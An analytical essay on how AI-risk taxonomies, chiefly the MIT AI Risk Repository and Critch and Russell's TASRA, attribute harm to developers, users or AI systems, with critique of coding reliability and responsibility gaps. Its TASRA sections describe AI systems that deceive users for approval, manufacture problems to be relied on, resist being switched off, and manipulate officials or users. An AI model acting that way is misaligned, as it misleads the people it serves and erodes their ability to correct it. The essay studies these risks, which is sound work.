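| 6.5 Governance failure | 4% | 30% | 57% | 18% | 25% | 41% |
| 7.1 Goal conflict between AI systems and people | 7% | 48% | 9% | 72% | 18% | 19% |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | 56% | 19% | 66% | 15% | 24% |

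Competitive dynamics is the subdomain closest to a heading for developer misconduct. It covers companies or states that race to build and deploy AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The longer description includes companies that cut corners on safety to stay ahead, or let their products cause pollution, mental illness or injustice because other people bear the harm. The percentages imply that the subdomain has only 19 entries, 13 of them coded as Human. A monopolist who skipped a test out of laziness would do the same damage as a company in a race, but would not belong here because the subdomain requires a competitor.

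Of those 19 entries, eight are coded as intentional, eight as unintentional and three as Other, which is an odd split for risks that are so alike. A company that rushes out a poorly tested product usually means to release it early but doesn't mean to hurt anyone. A writer can stress either the deliberate release or the unintended harm, and the coding depends on which one the writer stresses.

The governance failure subdomain is defined by regulators' lack of adequate rules and of oversight that keeps up with the technology. Developers have a secondary role in its description, which says they may release badly designed systems if the law gives them no reason to take safety engineering seriously, and that they know far more about their products than regulators do. About 23 of the subdomain's 56 entries are coded as pre-deployment, the highest share of any subdomain. Someone who searches for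 human pre-deployment risks to find careless companies may well find entries about slow legislatures instead.

Power centralisation has the highest human share of the five, but it has little to do with misconduct. The worry is that a few corporations or governments will control the most valuable AI, and that their systems will favour their owners. A company could bring this about honestly, by making the best product. The harm doesn't depend on a grab for power, though some of the entries surely involve one, since 38% of the risks here are both human and intentional.

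The repository covers misalignment in subdomain 7.1, on goal conflict. Under the subdomain's definition, misaligned behaviour "may be introduced by humans during design and development". The two examples are reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted, and goal misgeneralisation, in which it learns a goal that fits its training but produces the wrong behaviour elsewhere. Although the definition includes misalignment introduced by developers, only 9% of the risks in this subdomain are coded as Human. Most are coded as AI, including 49% coded as both AI and intentional.

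The website version weakens the link to developers slightly further. In the paper, misaligned behaviour that people have introduced may *result in* an AI using dangerous capabilities, such as deception, to seek power. On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's risk page, the behaviour may come from people *or* may *result from* an AI using those capabilities. The change may be careless editing, but it presents the AI's use of those capabilities as an alternative to poor design rather than a consequence of it. A coder who followed the website would therefore have more reason to leave the developer out.

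A careless company fits best under subdomain 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, which covers systems that fail at what they are supposed to do. The team found four kinds of failure in the documents. A system may lack the skill it needs, meet conditions that its training didn't cover, or break down when its input is noisy or hostile, or its designers may have made mistakes, such as leaving in a bug or not adding safeguards against unplanned uses. The subdomain holds 9% of all the risks, more than any other. But people cause only 19% of the risks in it, and where their intent is clear, it is nearly always coded as unintentional. Risks that people cause intentionally, such as a company selling a product it knows is unreliable, make up 1% of the subdomain.

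The five subdomains together hold about a quarter of the database, some 350 entries, and only about a third of these are Human. A patient reader could go through the remaining 120 or so and pick out the developers by hand. But even this would miss a good deal, because other companies' misdeeds turn up under quite different harms:

- The subdomain for inequality and jobs, 6.2, covers AI companies that exploit refugees, prisoners and poor people for piecework.
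- The one for the devaluation of human effort, 6.3, covers the use of copyrighted works as training data without permission.
- The one for lack of transparency, 7.4, covers companies that treat their data and methods as trade secrets.

This scattering is expected in a taxonomy that sorts by harm, and it isn't a fault in itself. The lack of a subdomain for how a company runs its own safety work is more surprising. The repository includes *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which has a chapter on organizational risks such as weak safety culture. The team coded the paper's risks under six subdomains, none of which covers what happens inside an organisation: disinformation and surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, power centralisation, competitive dynamics, governance failure and goal conflict.

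*TASRA* sorts harms by who is accountable, and it appears in four subdomains. The team's descriptions cite it for terrorism under weapons and mass harm, for polluting companies under competitive dynamics, and for laboratory leaks and addictive products under lack of capability. The team also found a governance failure in it. None of its risks is coded as Pre-deployment, although a laboratory leak is a very clear case of something going wrong before release.

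The four invented companies run into the same difficulty. Their model gave dangerous medical advice to people who asked in good faith. This closely matches an example in the description of subdomain 3.1, false or misleading information, in which a language model misleads a consumer about medical drugs, leading him to harm himself or others. Of the subdomain's 41 entries, 37 are coded as AI and one as Human. If a document described only the advice and the injured patient, a coder would probably choose AI, Unintentional and Post-deployment for both the careful company and the malicious one.

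### The wording problem

Coders have to follow the wording of the source, which hides the role of developers in particular. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that some authors writing about bias and discrimination ultimately meant to blame developers and designers, but phrased the text around the system ("the model generates…"), so coders assigned the risk to AI. Most people who write about AI use this phrasing, since it is shorter to write that a model discriminates than that a company trained it on prejudiced hiring decisions and didn't check the result.

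The effect on the totals could be large. Unfair discrimination makes up 6% of all risks, and 70% of those are coded as AI, which is about 4% of the database. If all of these authors had the developer in mind, the correct totals would be 43% for Human and 37% for AI, and people would replace AI systems as the leading cause of AI risk. If the coders also dated those risks to the training of the model, the human pre-deployment share would rise from about 6% to about 10%. This is an upper limit for this one subdomain, since some of the authors presumably did mean the model. But AI leads Human by only two percentage points, so recoding a little over a quarter of these entries would reverse the order.

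The same thing probably happens elsewhere. The definition of unequal performance across groups, 1.3, names "decisions in AI system design and biased training data" as the source. People make those decisions, yet 56% of the risks are coded as AI and 25% as Human. In their advice to industry, Slattery and colleagues point out that many risks "are presented as being about AI" although reducing them requires people to change how they design, develop, govern or use it. That seems right, and it is a reason not to assume that nobody at the company could have prevented the risks coded as AI.

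The rule is still worth keeping, because correcting the sources would have put the coders' own views of responsibility into the data. But under this rule, the Entity figures partly measure how people habitually talk about AI risks.

### One coder for each risk

Slattery and colleagues had one author copy each risk from its document and a different author code it. The coders discussed risks with the rest of the team when they thought it relevant, but no second person coded the same risk independently. For the first edition, a single author applied the Domain Taxonomy to all 777 entries. The advantage is that any idiosyncrasies in that author's coding are consistent across the entries, but readers can't identify them from the results.

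Researchers usually test the reliability of coding by having two people code the same entries separately and counting how often they agree. The April 2025 edition reports two such figures, but both measure agreement on which documents to include. Before screening, two authors each judged the same 23 randomly chosen records and agreed on 21 of them, or 91%. Later, they both read a tenth of the full texts, about nine of 91, and agreed on all of them. We can infer very little about the reliability of the coding from these figures, because deciding whether a paper proposes a general classification of AI risks is much easier than deciding whether to code a badly trained hiring program as Human or AI.

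Even a figure for the coding itself would need some care, because coders sometimes agree by luck. On Timing, 62% of the risks are Post-deployment, 25% are Other and 13% are Pre-deployment. Two people who handed out these labels at random, in these proportions, would still agree 0.62² + 0.25² + 0.13² = 46% of the time. A standard correction called Cohen's kappa takes this into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

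A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement on Timing is 46%, so if two coders agreed on the Timing of 80% of the risks, their kappa would be (0.80 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.63. On Intent, where the three levels are nearly equally common and chance agreement is 33%, the same 80% would give 0.70. A study that reported one overall percentage for the whole Causal Taxonomy could therefore make the Timing codes look more reliable than they are.

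Some disagreement between coders can be expected, because the early coders had trouble with "cause" and two of them found the definitions of intention too vague. Later changes may have fixed this, but the April 2025 edition has no retest to show it. Comparing the two taxonomies also gives a rough check on both. Risks in the false or misleading information subdomain are supposed to "occur accidentally", unlike deliberate disinformation, but four of its 41 entries are coded as Intentional. Two of those have AI as the cause, so perhaps the documents described systems that deceive people on purpose. If so, the Intent codes are right and the entries may belong in another subdomain. If not, the Intent codes are wrong. Four doubtful entries out of 41 is not terrible, but this check would catch only the most visible mistakes.

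Coding mistakes matter most for the small combinations, which include those that cover developer conduct. Human, Intentional and Post-deployment has about 250 entries, while Human, Intentional and Pre-deployment has about 28. If coders had put one in twenty of the larger group under the wrong timing, correcting the mistake would move 12 or 13 entries and increase the smaller group by almost half, but would barely change the larger one. It is still fairly safe to conclude that writers on AI risk discuss malicious users far more than malicious developers, but not that they discuss careless developers exactly twice as often as malicious ones, even though the recorded shares are 4% and 2%.

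In the April 2025 edition, the team did not assign causal codes to 222 of the 1,612 entries (14%), mostly because they were too vague. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's announcement of the December 2025 version described the repository as having "over 1,700 coded risks", but that figure matches the total number of entries, and the journal version reports 1,480 coded ones. Leaving vague entries uncoded is reasonable, but it could exclude a larger share of entries on developer conduct than on other subjects, since documents often mention governance and accountability in a heading with no explanation. The published totals don't show which subjects lost the most entries.

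### Automatic labels for real incidents

The same three questions are now also used to classify actual incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has MIT labels for 988 incidents. These labels come from automatic classification through the work of Simon Mylius. The database calls its description of the taxonomy provisional.

| Level | Repository, April 2025 | AI Incident Database |
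|---|---|---|
| Human | 39% | 281 incidents (28%) |
| AI | 41% | 699 incidents (71%) |
| Entity: Other | 20% | 8 incidents (1%) |
| Intentional | 34% | 416 incidents (42%) |
| Unintentional | 35% | 560 incidents (57%) |
| Intent: Other | 31% | 12 incidents (1%) |
| Pre-deployment | 13% | 22 incidents (2%) |
| Post-deployment | 62% | 958 incidents (97%) |
| Timing: Other | 25% | 8 incidents (1%) |

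The incidents are better evidence of harm than a list of predictions, but they don't by themselves show that AI is to blame far more often than experts thought. Journalists and volunteers have to notice an incident before it can enter the collection, and they notice a chatbot's scandalous answer more easily than a decision in a meeting. News reports also use the same shorthand as the research papers. For example, journalists may write that a car hit a pedestrian, and a court may find years later that an engineer had switched off the brake.

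The near disappearance of Other is harder to explain by the incidents alone. Specific events should be less ambiguous than general warnings, which would explain some of the drop. But real accidents often involve a developer, a user and an AI system together, so it is hard to believe that only eight of 988 cases had an unclear or mixed main cause. An automatic classifier may be biased toward definite labels. The database also uses the older definition of Other, which doesn't mention harm caused jointly by people and AI, so those cases fit it less clearly. The taxonomy page doesn't report how often a human reader would agree with the labels.

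The incidents also differ from the repository's risks in subject. The database lists 948 of the incidents under five domains: malicious use, system failures, discrimination, misinformation, and privacy and security. If each incident has one domain, at most 40 are left for the other two, one of which covers power centralisation, competitive dynamics and governance failure. That domain has 19% of the risks in the repository. The small number of incidents doesn't show that companies rarely cut corners, because a reporter can't witness a race between developers on a particular day, only its results, which are listed under other headings. Lack of capability or robustness has 253 incidents, the most of any subdomain, and a missing test or an ignored warning could have caused any of them.

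Timing is the least informative part of the coding. Almost everything that reaches the news involves a product people are already using, so 97% of the incidents are coded as Post-deployment, regardless of when the company made its mistake.

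## How does the Critch and Russell taxonomy classify harm by who is accountable?

*TASRA* (2023), by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, sorts AI harms by whose actions led to them, whether those people acted as one group, and whether they acted deliberately. It starts with the people who made the technology, whereas coders and reporters tend to attribute a harm to whatever acted last, which is often the AI system. The taxonomy has no type for an AI system that acts on its own, so anyone using it has to trace each harm back to people, even if they find that nobody in particular was in charge.

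### Five questions

The taxonomy is a decision tree for classifying society-scale harm, which includes harm to individuals if it is widespread enough, though Critch and Russell give no numerical threshold. The reader answers up to five yes-or-no questions about the AI's creators and stops at the first "no".

| Question about the creators | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the AI? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
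| Do they expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference |
| Are they mainly state actors? | 5. Criminal weaponization |

Answering yes to all five questions leads to the sixth type, state weaponization. Suppose instead that a company supplies an AI homework tutor to every school in a country, expects it to do a lot of good, and finds some years later that the pupils have learned less. The first three answers are yes, yes and no, so the harm is classified as worse than expected, and the questions about intent and governments are not asked.

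### Harm with no single creator

Critch and Russell use the 2010 "flash crash" as their real-world example of diffusion of responsibility, because no single firm had created what caused the harm. Trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage.

Their longest story, the Production Web, is a much more extreme case. Competing software firms sell assistants that advise managers, and the managers find they can leave nearly all their work to the software. Fully automated companies decide and trade faster, so companies that keep human staff fall behind and close. For a while most people are better off, since goods get cheaper and workers who lose their jobs mostly get generous severance. The automated firms in materials, construction, utilities, freight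 and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until they can run without input from anyone else. Their goals are a vague mix of profit, size, market share and status, which the software picked up by imitating human executives. None of these goals protects farmland or breathable air. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on these firms for their basic needs and can't simply switch them off.

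The story depends on large assumptions, above all that governments fail for years to agree on when to slow down. Critch and Russell defend the general idea by pointing to the oil industry, which people built and now find very hard to regulate.

No company in the story does anything that a court could easily call wrong, so the remedies concern the whole system. Critch and Russell want regulators to classify and test algorithms as they do food and drugs. They compare the problem to traces of lead in food. No single meal does noticeable harm, so people can't detect the lead themselves, but an agency that tests everybody's food can. They also want at least one institution to monitor the combined activity of the world's algorithms and check that people can still shut down or redirect them. Companies might have to report how much computing power they use, as they already do for money and controlled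 substances. Finally, they call for a new technical discipline to analyse how algorithms and societies affect each other, since a regulator could not do this work without one.

### Harm that the creators did not expect

Harm is "bigger than expected" when the creators did not think their technology would matter much to society. In the story "Hate Speech Leak", a social media company wants a tool that detects hate speech. To test it, researchers train a program to write large amounts of new, inventive hate speech. The detector becomes very good, but the test material leaks onto the internet, and people who want to stir up hatred reuse its arguments as "scientifically proven insults".

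In another story of this type, a company tests an advice chatbot for six months, and almost no users regret talking to it. The company releases a free version, and more than half of all people in their twenties start using it regularly. The bot often advises them to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress. Someone who got this advice alone would probably think about leaving college and then forget it, but whole groups of friends now get it at once, and many of them quit college or their jobs together. The trial missed this because it did not recruit groups of friends.

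Critch and Russell propose professional standards that encourage developers to predict such outcomes. They also want AI systems that can estimate how large an effect an action will have and that avoid large effects outside their own field. A system should also be able to estimate roughly how many copies of it are running. For example, one copy of a bot might give someone a pleasant walk by persuading him to have lunch in Central Park, but a million copies giving the same advice would make the park unbearable. In 2023 these methods were preliminary, and hardly anyone had tried them in real settings.

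"Worse than expected" covers technology that was meant to have a large effect, usually a good one. In the Corrupt Mediator, a company sells software that helps governments negotiate with their neighbours. The software learns from how much officials use it, which the company takes as a sign that it works well. It therefore learns to please officials by settling small disputes, and to make the agreements between their governments so complicated that the governments can't manage without it. International trade slowly declines and wars become more frequent.

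Critch and Russell discuss AI alignment under this type. They use the term narrowly, to mean getting one AI system to serve one user's interests, and they treat it as the simplest case of delegating a task. A system that learns from its user's approval may trick the user into thinking it is helpful. If it learns from how much the user relies on it, it may create new problems for the user to bring to it, which Critch and Russell call racketeering. The system also has a reason to stop the user from turning it off.

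One partial remedy is an assistance game, a mathematical set-up in which the system tries to satisfy a user's preferences without being sure what they are, and learns about them from what the user does. Deceiving the user is then a poor strategy, because it spoils the system's evidence about what the user wants. But the system can still malfunction if its designers specify the game wrongly, and the simplest version doesn't account for the possibility that the system will change the user's preferences.

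The problem gets harder when more people are involved. Critch and Russell count at least four parties for any system meant to benefit society: the system, its creators, its users and everybody else. If many systems serve many groups, they may undo each other's work, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where everyone pursues their own advantage and ends up worse off. The Corrupt Mediator story shows why satisfying the user is not enough. The officials liked the software, but most of the people who suffered from the wars had presumably never used it.

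### Harm that the creators foresaw

Willful indifference is the type closest to developer misconduct. In the story that illustrates it, a company called X-corp uses automated A/B testing, which tries out different versions of a product on users and keeps whichever does better. The testing system finds that X-corp gains users when its existing users cause each other problems that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that the company does too little to check whether the product benefits anyone, but it never seems to be a convenient time to change a profitable strategy. One of them gets a non-profit to audit the company. The auditors can't make sense of the testing system, and no regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible. They find no fault, and X-corp continues to grow and harm its users.

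Because X-corp had no wish to use better technology, Critch and Russell look mainly to laws, professional codes and political pressure. Companies with many users would have to keep records of how their products affect people's well-being, and outsiders would continually examine these companies, as they do food and drug companies. The technical remedy is to build AI systems that people can interpret, so that auditors can do their job and an indifferent company has fewer chances to "look the other way".

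X-corp's testing system and the mediation software both learned their harmful behaviour by themselves. A coder for the MIT repository who read a one-line description of either would probably label the Entity as AI. *TASRA* treats the company as accountable in both cases and distinguishes them only by what the company knew. This makes it more useful than the MIT labels for anyone interested in developers.

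### Harm that somebody wanted

Critch and Russell give no story for criminal weaponization because they think readers can easily imagine one. A criminal might load explosives onto a delivery drone, or alter a therapy program so that it causes trauma.

Critch and Russell's remedy comes from cryptography. Suppose a company wants to release a program that describes pictures, without letting strangers use it to track people. The company adds a check that rejects any picture with a person in it, but a hacker could take the program apart and run only the part that writes descriptions. Obfuscation scrambles the code so that the program gives the same answers but nobody can easily separate its parts. By 2023, cryptographers had made progress on the theory of a rigorous form of obfuscation, but it was still too inefficient to be practical.

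The same tools might keep AI weapons away from states that have no strong AI laboratories. Critch and Russell offer less for states that do have them. Their main idea, which they call a long shot, is that AI might reduce the incentives for war by helping countries find acceptable treaties or share control of powerful systems. But an AI mediator could also get two countries to sign a treaty that works like a bet. Both would think they had a good deal because they disagreed about what would happen, and one would later find that it had lost.

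### Does every harm have a place?

Critch and Russell claim that their tree is exhaustive, and the argument is short. Call the five yes answers A, B, C, D and E. The six types are then:

1. not A
2. A, but not B
3. A and B, but not C
4. A, B and C, but not D
5. A, B, C and D, but not E
6. A, B, C, D and E

Each question splits whatever the previous ones left over, so no harm can escape all six types and no harm can fall under two. This is the method that Critch and Russell borrowed from fault tree analysis. (An engineer's fault tree can usually also show failures that combine, such as a fuel leak and a broken alarm. The *TASRA* tree has only alternatives.)

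Critch and Russell criticise Yampolskiy's earlier pathways as not exhaustive, because he assumed that the creators of a dangerous system share one intention. If several systems with different objectives cause a harm together, there may be no single intent behind it. This seems true of the flash crash, where each trading program may have done what its maker wanted, so it is hard to say whose purpose or mistake the crash was. Critch and Russell put all such cases under diffusion of responsibility, which they describe as a hedge in case the other five types leave something out.

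The tree's logic is sound if every question has an answer, but "primarily", "major" and "substantial" are all vague, and a company may not have a single expectation, just as a group of companies has no single intention. At X-corp some employees saw the danger, and their managers may not have believed them. Critch and Russell's objection to Yampolskiy therefore also applies to their own tree, even within one company. The best reply is that a company, unlike a market, has people whose job is to decide for it, so one can ask what they expected. This test is usually good enough, though it rewards managers who avoid hearing bad news.

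A taxonomy can be exhaustive without being useful, so Critch and Russell also ask whether it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. The diffusion of responsibility category does well by this standard, because people looking for one misaligned system or one criminal would miss the Production Web. When Critch announced *TASRA* on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, he wrote that many of its ideas would not be new to readers there, but he hoped it would make the case to everyone else for finding risks by logically exhaustive arguments. The announcement drew almost no discussion on the forum.

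### Five questions, but only six answers

The tree classifies harm by whether the creators are unified, what scale of impact they expect, whether they expect serious risk, whether they intend harm, and whether they act for a state. Five independent yes-or-no questions would allow 32 combinations of answers, but the tree has only six endpoints because the reader stops at the first "no". Diffusion of responsibility covers 16 of the combinations, "bigger than expected" covers 8, "worse than expected" 4, willful indifference 2, and the two kinds of weaponization 1 each.

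Many of the missing combinations would be meaningless, since a scattered crowd of firms has no joint intention to record, but others are possible. For example, a gang might write a program to extort money from one hospital, and the code might unexpectedly spread and shut down thousands of others. The gang did not expect a major impact on society, so the harm is classified as "bigger than expected", the same category as a leak from a well-meaning laboratory. The type doesn't record whether the gang meant to hurt anyone. The police would need to know that, even though the gang did not plan harm on this scale and better containment would help against both events.

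The order of the questions can therefore change how a harm is classified. If intent came second, the gang would fall under criminal weaponization. A grid that recorded all five answers would not depend on their order, but it would be less simple than six named types, each with its own story and remedies.

### Where the four companies go

The tree can also sort the four invented companies whose model gave dangerous medical advice, provided the advice hurt enough people to count as a harm to society and each company expected its model to have a major impact. The last row shows the additional company discussed earlier, which tested its model properly and released it with a warning about the likely harm.

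| Company | Answers | Type |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Careful | yes, yes, no | Worse than expected |
| (b) Careless | yes, yes, no | Worse than expected |
| (c) Aware and indifferent | yes, yes, yes, no | Willful indifference |
| (d) Malicious | yes, yes, yes, yes, no | Criminal weaponization |
| Tested and warned | yes, yes, yes, no | Willful indifference |

Critch and Russell ask separately whether the creators expected harm and whether they wanted it. Their taxonomy therefore has one type for indifferent companies and another for malicious ones, which is an important advantage over the fixed lists.

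The taxonomy puts careful and careless companies in the same type because its decision tree has no question about care. In one of Critch and Russell's "worse than expected" stories, an email assistant learns to make its users anxious about each other, because nervous users accept more of its suggestions. It takes years for everyone to notice, and the creators then wish they had asked users how they felt about their email, which would have taken little effort. Some readers would call that bad luck and others negligence. The type is the same either way, and so is the main remedy, which is to measure whether people benefit from a product and not only how much they use it. A paper about prevention can therefore reasonably leave out care, but a regulator deciding whether to punish the company also needs to ask how careful it was.

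The company that tested and warned fares worse, since it falls into the same type as X-corp. Critch and Russell describe indifferent creators as "unconcerned" about the moral consequences of what they make, which does not fit a company that worried, tested and published a warning. But concern appears only in the description of the type, not in the questions used to assign it. If the company argued that it expected no substantial risk on balance because the benefits were larger, the tree would put an injury that the company had predicted in print under "worse than expected". Neither result is satisfactory, and a drug maker would face this problem with almost every product.

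### Is indifference a type of its own?

Critch and Russell begin their discussion of willful indifference by saying that all the harms they have covered so far become more likely if the creators don't care about the moral consequences. This suggests that indifference is less a kind of harm than a condition that can accompany several kinds. For example, if a dozen reckless firms together cause a market crash, the tree puts the crash under diffusion of responsibility and leaves out the firms' recklessness. A separate yes-or-no label for indifference, which could be added to any type of harm, would include it.

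Under the tree's definitions, a company can't both fail to expect a harm and be willfully indifferent to it. A harm is bigger or worse than expected only if the creators did not expect it. Once X-corp's managers believe their employees, they expect the harm, and it becomes one of willful indifference. The remedy also changes, because a company that doesn't know what its product is doing needs better measurements, while one that knows and doesn't care needs outside pressure. By Critch and Russell's standard of usefulness, this difference in remedy is a good reason to keep willful indifference as a type.

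The reply works for single companies but not for the dozen reckless firms. It also means that the type can change over time. X-corp may well have started its testing system in good faith and learned about the harm a year later. Critch and Russell don't specify whether the questions concern what the creators expected at release or what they expected while the harm went on. One could classify the first year as "worse than expected" and the rest as willful indifference, which seems accurate but gives one product two types.

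### Who counts as a creator?

A footnote in *TASRA* discusses Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within a day, after users got it to post racist abuse. Critch and Russell consider Tay a better example of "worse than expected" than of "bigger than expected", since Microsoft released it intentionally and wanted it to talk to all of society. They add that Tay might belong under criminal weaponization, and suggest that the safety problems of Microsoft's later Bing chatbot are similar.

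If the creators of Tay were Microsoft's staff, the tree's questions have fairly clear answers. The company was unified, wanted a large audience, and presumably did not expect a serious risk, so the harm falls under "worse than expected". It falls under "criminal weaponization" only if the users who taught Tay to be abusive count among its creators. This one debatable case does not undermine the logic of the branches, because the dispute is about who made Tay what it became. But the same dispute will come up whenever an outsider misuses somebody else's AI, which is one of the most common worries about the technology.

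The questions in the tree are about a system's creators. A fraudster who uses an honest company's model did not create it, so a reader who follows the questions strictly will classify the fraud by what the company expected. If the company did not foresee much risk, the fraud is "worse than expected", and if it did, the fraud is willful indifference. Yet the text on criminal weaponization is about outsiders like this fraudster, who get hold of a useful program and use it for harm. Treating anyone who modifies a system as the creator of the modified version would resolve this conflict for the drone with explosives, but it works much less well for a person who only types a request into a chatbot.

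A malicious company has the opposite problem, since it fits the question but perhaps not the name of the type, criminal weaponization. Critch and Russell attribute this type to "criminal entities", but a company might build a system to ruin its critics' lives in a country where no law forbids this. Classification should follow the question, which is only whether the creators act for a state. Any private group that intends harm then belongs here, whatever the local law, and deliberate mass injury is a crime almost everywhere anyway.

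Obfuscation protects an honest developer's program against dishonest users, so it doesn't fit the case of a developer who wants to hurt people and has no reason to install it. The audits and regulations that Critch and Russell propose for X-corp would be more useful against such a company. The two types with the most serious developer misconduct therefore need some of the same remedies, although the tree separates them.

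### The same types in the MIT repository

*A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025), a paper on AI auditing and governance, lists the taxonomy among its references. Slattery and colleagues coded the taxonomy's risks for the MIT repository. They cite the taxonomy as an example of a causal framework, one about how, when or why risks arise, but they also had to assign its risks to their domains of harm.

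The MIT team's published tables show which levels and subdomains each document's risks fall under, but they don't give the codes for each type. The causal labels below therefore come from applying the repository's definitions to Critch and Russell's short descriptions of the types. The last column gives the subdomain where the MIT team's descriptions use wording from that type.

| Type in *TASRA* | Likely causal labels | MIT subdomain |
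|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | AI or Other, Unintentional, Post-deployment | Perhaps governance failure |
| Bigger than expected | AI, Unintentional, Other | Lack of capability or robustness |
| Worse than expected | AI, Unintentional, Post-deployment | None clearly |
| Willful indifference | Human, Intentional, Post-deployment or Other | Competitive dynamics |
| Criminal weaponization | Human, Intentional, Post-deployment or Other | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm |
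| State weaponization | Human, Intentional, Post-deployment | None clearly |

The causal labels merge most of the distinctions Critch and Russell draw. The last three types all become Human and Intentional, because the MIT definition of intention covers any outcome that someone expected while pursuing a goal. X-corp, a terrorist and an army would then differ at most in timing. The two types of unexpected harm both become AI and Unintentional, and the description leaves out the company that built the system. But Critch and Russell don't classify by timing, so they would give the same type to a leak before release and a failure years afterwards. Neither scheme records whether the developer took proper care.

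Slattery and colleagues coded the paper's risks only as Human or AI, never as Other. This is most surprising for diffusion of responsibility, which is about harm for which no one party is accountable. The original wording may explain the coding. Critch and Russell write that "automated processes can cause societal harm", so a coder who follows the text would choose AI. The narrower definition of Other in earlier editions may also have contributed.

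The domains scatter the six types more widely. The paper falls under four subdomains, which belong to three different domains. The average document in the repository covers eight subdomains, but *TASRA* was never meant to be a list of harms. Some of the placements change the meaning. Competitive dynamics is an odd place for wording from willful indifference, because a profitable product is enough for X-corp to ignore its employees, even without a rival. Laboratory leaks and addictive products, which Critch and Russell classify by what the creators expected, appear as the results of design oversights.

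The MIT team put none of the paper's risks under goal conflict, the subdomain for misaligned AI, although Critch and Russell discuss systems that deceive their users or resist being turned off. This is probably because the team copied risk categories from each document, and this paper has no separate category for misalignment, which it covers in its analysis of harm that is worse than expected. The Production Web and X-corp stories, which fall under two other types, also involve software that pursues the wrong goals. Critch and Russell treat misalignment as something that can happen whether developers are scattered, mistaken or indifferent, so it is not an alternative to developer conduct in their tree.

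## Who counts as the actor when developer, user and AI system all contribute?

Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines. The developer skipped a safety test, the hospital skipped its own review, and the chatbot recommends a tablet that puts a patient in intensive care. A coder who uses the MIT taxonomy has to choose one Entity for this case, or choose Other. The choice is hard because people use "cause" to mean several different things.

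The nearest cause is whatever acted last before the harm. Here that was the chatbot or, strictly, the patient who swallowed the tablet. A necessary cause is anything without which the harm would not have happened. There are usually many, and here they include the hospital's decision to buy a chatbot. The accountable party is whoever must answer for the harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a philosophy chapter, uses an example to separate accountability from causation. A scientist gets a fly in her eye, stumbles and breaks a tube of poison, which kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her the way they would if she had dropped the tube on purpose. The chapter also covers duties that come with a role, such as checking the tubes for cracks. If the scientist had neglected that duty, people could fairly blame her even though she meant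 no harm.

Slattery and colleagues ask their coders which entity the source presents as the main cause, so the answer in the hospital case could vary between newspapers. *TASRA*, by Critch and Russell, classifies risks by whose actions led to them, and it starts with the developer even if every newspaper blamed the chatbot. Neither scheme has a separate category for the hospital, which used the chatbot but did not create it.

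It is easy to confuse causing a risk with being accountable for it. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* describes the MIT Entity label as "the entity responsible for the risk", so a reader could take the label "AI" to mean that the AI is to blame.

### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. People usually blame whoever is at the top, or the whole organisation. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each official personally, by whether the official's conduct contributed to the result and whether the official acted willingly. He also examined when officials' standard excuses on these two points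 should count, such as the excuse that the decision would have gone through without them.

The 2025 chapter uses the *Herald of Free Enterprise* to illustrate the problem. The ferry capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and another had not checked them. The ship was already unstable, and its designers had not fitted a light that might have warned the captain. Several people were responsible, but it is very hard to work out each person's share.

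At least as many people contribute to an AI product. Engineers write the software, testers look for faults, designers decide which warnings the user sees, and a customer chooses the settings. Thompson's approach suggests examining each person's part in turn, which takes more work than classifying the actor as "Human". Under this approach, the developer can't avoid responsibility by pointing out that the hospital was careless too.

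### Is there sometimes nobody to blame?

With an ordinary machine, it is fairly clear who is responsible. If a man burns down his house with a candle that works normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, explained this in terms of control. Instructions tell the user what a machine will do, and so transfer control of it from the manufacturer to the user. Matthias argued that it is unjust to hold someone responsible for something he couldn't control.

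Machines that learn while in use disrupt this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this because the system had changed its own settings since installation. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them, and he called this the responsibility gap. It differs from the problem of many hands because several people were responsible for the ferry disaster, whereas if Matthias is right about the lift, investigators could learn every fact about the incident and still find nobody responsible.

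The argument is weaker than it looks in most cases where a developer's conduct matters. Matthias conceded in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. The same applies to the hospital's chatbot. Its developer couldn't have predicted the particular answer it gave that patient, but could have predicted that an untested chatbot would get some answers wrong. At most, the gap covers a company that tested properly and could not have foreseen the harm. Even then, according to *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, some philosophers doubt whether such a case is a gap or simply an accident. Matthias described how society already uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

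Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. The 2025 chapter takes this view and adds that a gap would not necessarily be a problem even if it existed. On its account of roles, developers have a stronger duty than other engineers to think about what could go wrong, because they can't predict exactly what an autonomous system will decide. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) gives a different reply, arguing that the supposed gap always turns out to be either the problem of many hands or a question about whether groups can be responsible.

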